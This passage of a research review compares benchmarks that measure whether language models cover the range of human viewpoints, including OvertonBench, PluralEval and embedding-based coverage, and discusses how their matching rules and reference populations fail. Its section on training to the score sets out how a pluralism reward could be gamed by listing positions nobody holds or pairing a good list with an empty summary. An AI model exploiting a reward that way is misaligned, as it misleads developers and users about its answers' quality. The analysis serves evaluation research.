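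In another of their tests, models had to decide whether a paragraph was mostly for or against a claim. Of the 34 paragraphs that all the models got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. A coverage judge could make the same mistake and count a viewpoint as represented because the response mentions it before rejecting it.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compare model responses with individual human ones, so they don't need a list of viewpoints. They turn the responses into embeddings and count a human response as covered if a model response is within a set distance of it. They set this to the median distance between a human response and its 15th nearest human neighbour. In one of their examples, people suggested using a rope to lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, make a swing or replace a belt. A model suggested lassoing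 cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human responses, and two of its three responses are close to a human one.

They applied this method to five open models and three creative tasks. For comparison, they measured how well a second group of human responses, equal in number to the model's, covered the first group.

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by other people | Model responses near a human one | Other people's responses near a human one |
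|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Lists of unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

The models nearly always stayed within the range of human responses (high validity) but reached less than half of it (low coverage). People left that range more often than the models did, so a validity slightly below 1 is normal for human writing. A model may reach 1 by staying with the most common ideas. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of uses for an object from 0.208 to 0.495, but also moved more responses outside the human range.

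The comparison with a second human sample would improve the other benchmarks too. OvertonBench sets 1.0 as the maximum, but does not show how many groups would feel represented by a careful person's answer. Yang and colleagues' method would need a different matching rule for contested questions, because embeddings can place opposite stances close together.

| Method | Source of the reference | Rule for a match | Main result |
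|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Votes and ratings by 1,208 people in the US | The viewpoint's holders give a mean rating of at least 4 | Models score 0.35 to 0.42 |
| PluralEval | About 1,200 Reddit threads | A language model finds the viewpoint in the response | Coverage falls when users reveal their beliefs |
| PERSPECTRA | 762 opinions from Kialo | Two texts come from the same original opinion | The best model counts opinions correctly 36.2% of the time |
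| Yang and colleagues | Human responses to creative tasks | Two embeddings are within a set distance | Models cover 35% to 47% of human responses |

These results are not comparable because each method uses a different rule for what counts as a match. *Argument Collapse* (2026) uses two rules to compare the supporting arguments in human and model essays that share a main argument. The overlap was 9.7% when only equivalent arguments counted as matches, and 43.8% when strongly overlapping ones also counted. Guiding the models towards particular positions raised the strict figure to 12.8% but lowered the loose one to 42.9%, so whether the guidance appears to help depends on the rule.

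### What a high score can hide

A reference list can only contain the viewpoints of the people who supplied it. OvertonBench reflects opinion in the United States, and a response that covers that opinion well might omit positions common in India or Brazil. One reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

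Even within one country, the list will miss some viewpoints. About 60 people answered each OvertonBench question. If 1% of the population holds a viewpoint, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 random people hold it. In that case, a model that expressed the viewpoint would get no credit for it, and a validity score would count it as an error. Low validity is therefore weaker evidence of noise when the reference sample is small.

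Feeling represented is also different from being described accurately. A participant might give a high rating to a response that repeats a false belief, or a low rating to one that states their position correctly and then criticises it. Tone could affect the ratings too, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they have yet to study the effects of length and hedging. But people who hold a viewpoint are well placed to notice when a response caricatures it, which an automatic matching rule could easily miss.

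Methods that only check whether a viewpoint appears can give full coverage to a response that lists all five positions on the car ban in one sentence without explaining why anyone holds them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured mention and emphasis separately in responses to difficult medical decisions. The models averaged 0.86 for mentioning the relevant values but 0.61 for giving them balanced attention. OvertonBench is probably less vulnerable to bare lists, since a person whose position gets half a sentence may not feel "mostly represented".

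### When the score becomes the target

These weaknesses matter more if developers train models to raise the score. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small models. Their reference comes from a dataset of machine-written perspectives on everyday situations, which people later reviewed. The model first writes a list of perspectives and then a summary for the reader. Its reward is

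Reward = a × coverage + b × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match a perspective on the model's list. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives on the list divided by the list's length. The format term adds at most 0.2 for correct layout. The researchers choose the weights *a* and *b*.

Perspectives on the same situation often share moral or legal phrases, which raised their embedding similarity even when their arguments differed. As a result, several items on the model's list could match the same reference perspective. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by masking words from the prompt and allowing each reference perspective only one match.

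Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score from 16.6 to 46.7 on a separate test that checks whether the response entails each reference perspective. The untrained model scored only 27.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. The test uses a different matching method from the reward, so the model did not merely learn to exploit the embeddings. However, the test perspectives came from the same dataset, and the model had been trained to write in a similar format. Fu and colleagues also report good results on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people.

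The formula has no term for validity, so it can still reward a model for listing a position that nobody holds. Suppose a list has five perspectives, four of them distinct, so its uniqueness is 4/5 = 0.80. Adding a position that nobody holds raises uniqueness to 5/6 = 0.83 and leaves coverage unchanged, so the reward goes up. The reward also depends almost entirely on the list. The summary, which is the part meant for readers, affects only a small format bonus for reusing the names of the perspectives. A model could therefore earn nearly the full reward with a good list and a summary that explains nothing. These are risks in the design, and the reported results do not show that the trained models behaved this way.

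Selecting models by score can cause similar problems even without training on the reward. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that developers use the automated judge to choose the best few of many candidate models, then test those with people. This favours candidates that the judge overrates, as it did Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human test would reveal the error, but it would not include better candidates that the judge had rejected.

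### Which viewpoints should count

Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or substantial public support. An answer can meet one condition without the other, as when a popular belief has little evidence behind it. OvertonBench counts any viewpoint that emerges from the votes, including those with one holder, without directly checking either condition.

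Giving every viewpoint equal weight protects minority viewpoints, but it also makes the score depend on how finely the list divides each side. The car-ban list has three viewpoints that favour a ban and two that oppose one. A response that presented only the case for a ban would score 3/5, and one that presented only the case against would score 2/5. If the list split the trade argument into two viewpoints, one about shops and one about restaurants, both responses would score 3/6, even though people's opinions would be the same.

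Weighting by popularity largely solves this problem, because splitting a viewpoint in two also divides its holders between the halves. One of PluralEval's reviewers argued for weighting, saying that the Overton window depends on public support. Mundada and colleagues replied that most research on language models treats the window as an unweighted set of reasonable answers. With weighting, however, a model can score well while ignoring small groups, which is a realistic concern. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 public comments, and every model was worse at representing people who thought their opinion was in the minority than at representing others.

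*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three concepts of diversity, which can favor different sets of responses. Under the egalitarian concept, a group is most diverse when every kind has an equal share, so the ideal set of ten responses would contain two for each car-ban viewpoint. Under the representative concept, the shares should match those in a population, so an uneven set like Sample B can be ideal. Under the normic concept, a group is more diverse the more it departs from whatever people treat as the norm. If the norm is supporting a ban for the sake of clean air, Sample C is more diverse than Sample B, because five of its ten responses depart from the norm, compared with three in B.

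Both the representative concept and any reference list drawn from a survey require a choice of population. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a goal for pluralism and a human population to measure it against. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and all four measured coverage for a single overall population, not separately for different countries or social groups. A response could therefore score well for a nation as a whole while omitting a disagreement that matters mainly within one religious community.

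A test can also count valid answers instead of the people who hold them. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a system can represent every group and still present only a small part of what those groups know. On the car question, such a system might quote a shopkeeper, a cyclist and a parent but leave out the exemption for residents because none of the three proposed it. Counting valid answers would reveal the omission, but someone must decide which answers are valid, and the paper leaves that to an external standard.

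People may not agree on such a standard even for factual questions. For *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database. The legitimate answer for each claim depends on whose sources and authorities one accepts. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. Scoring against a list with one "correct" answer per claim would have given full marks to a model that gave those answers and never mentioned that others reject them.
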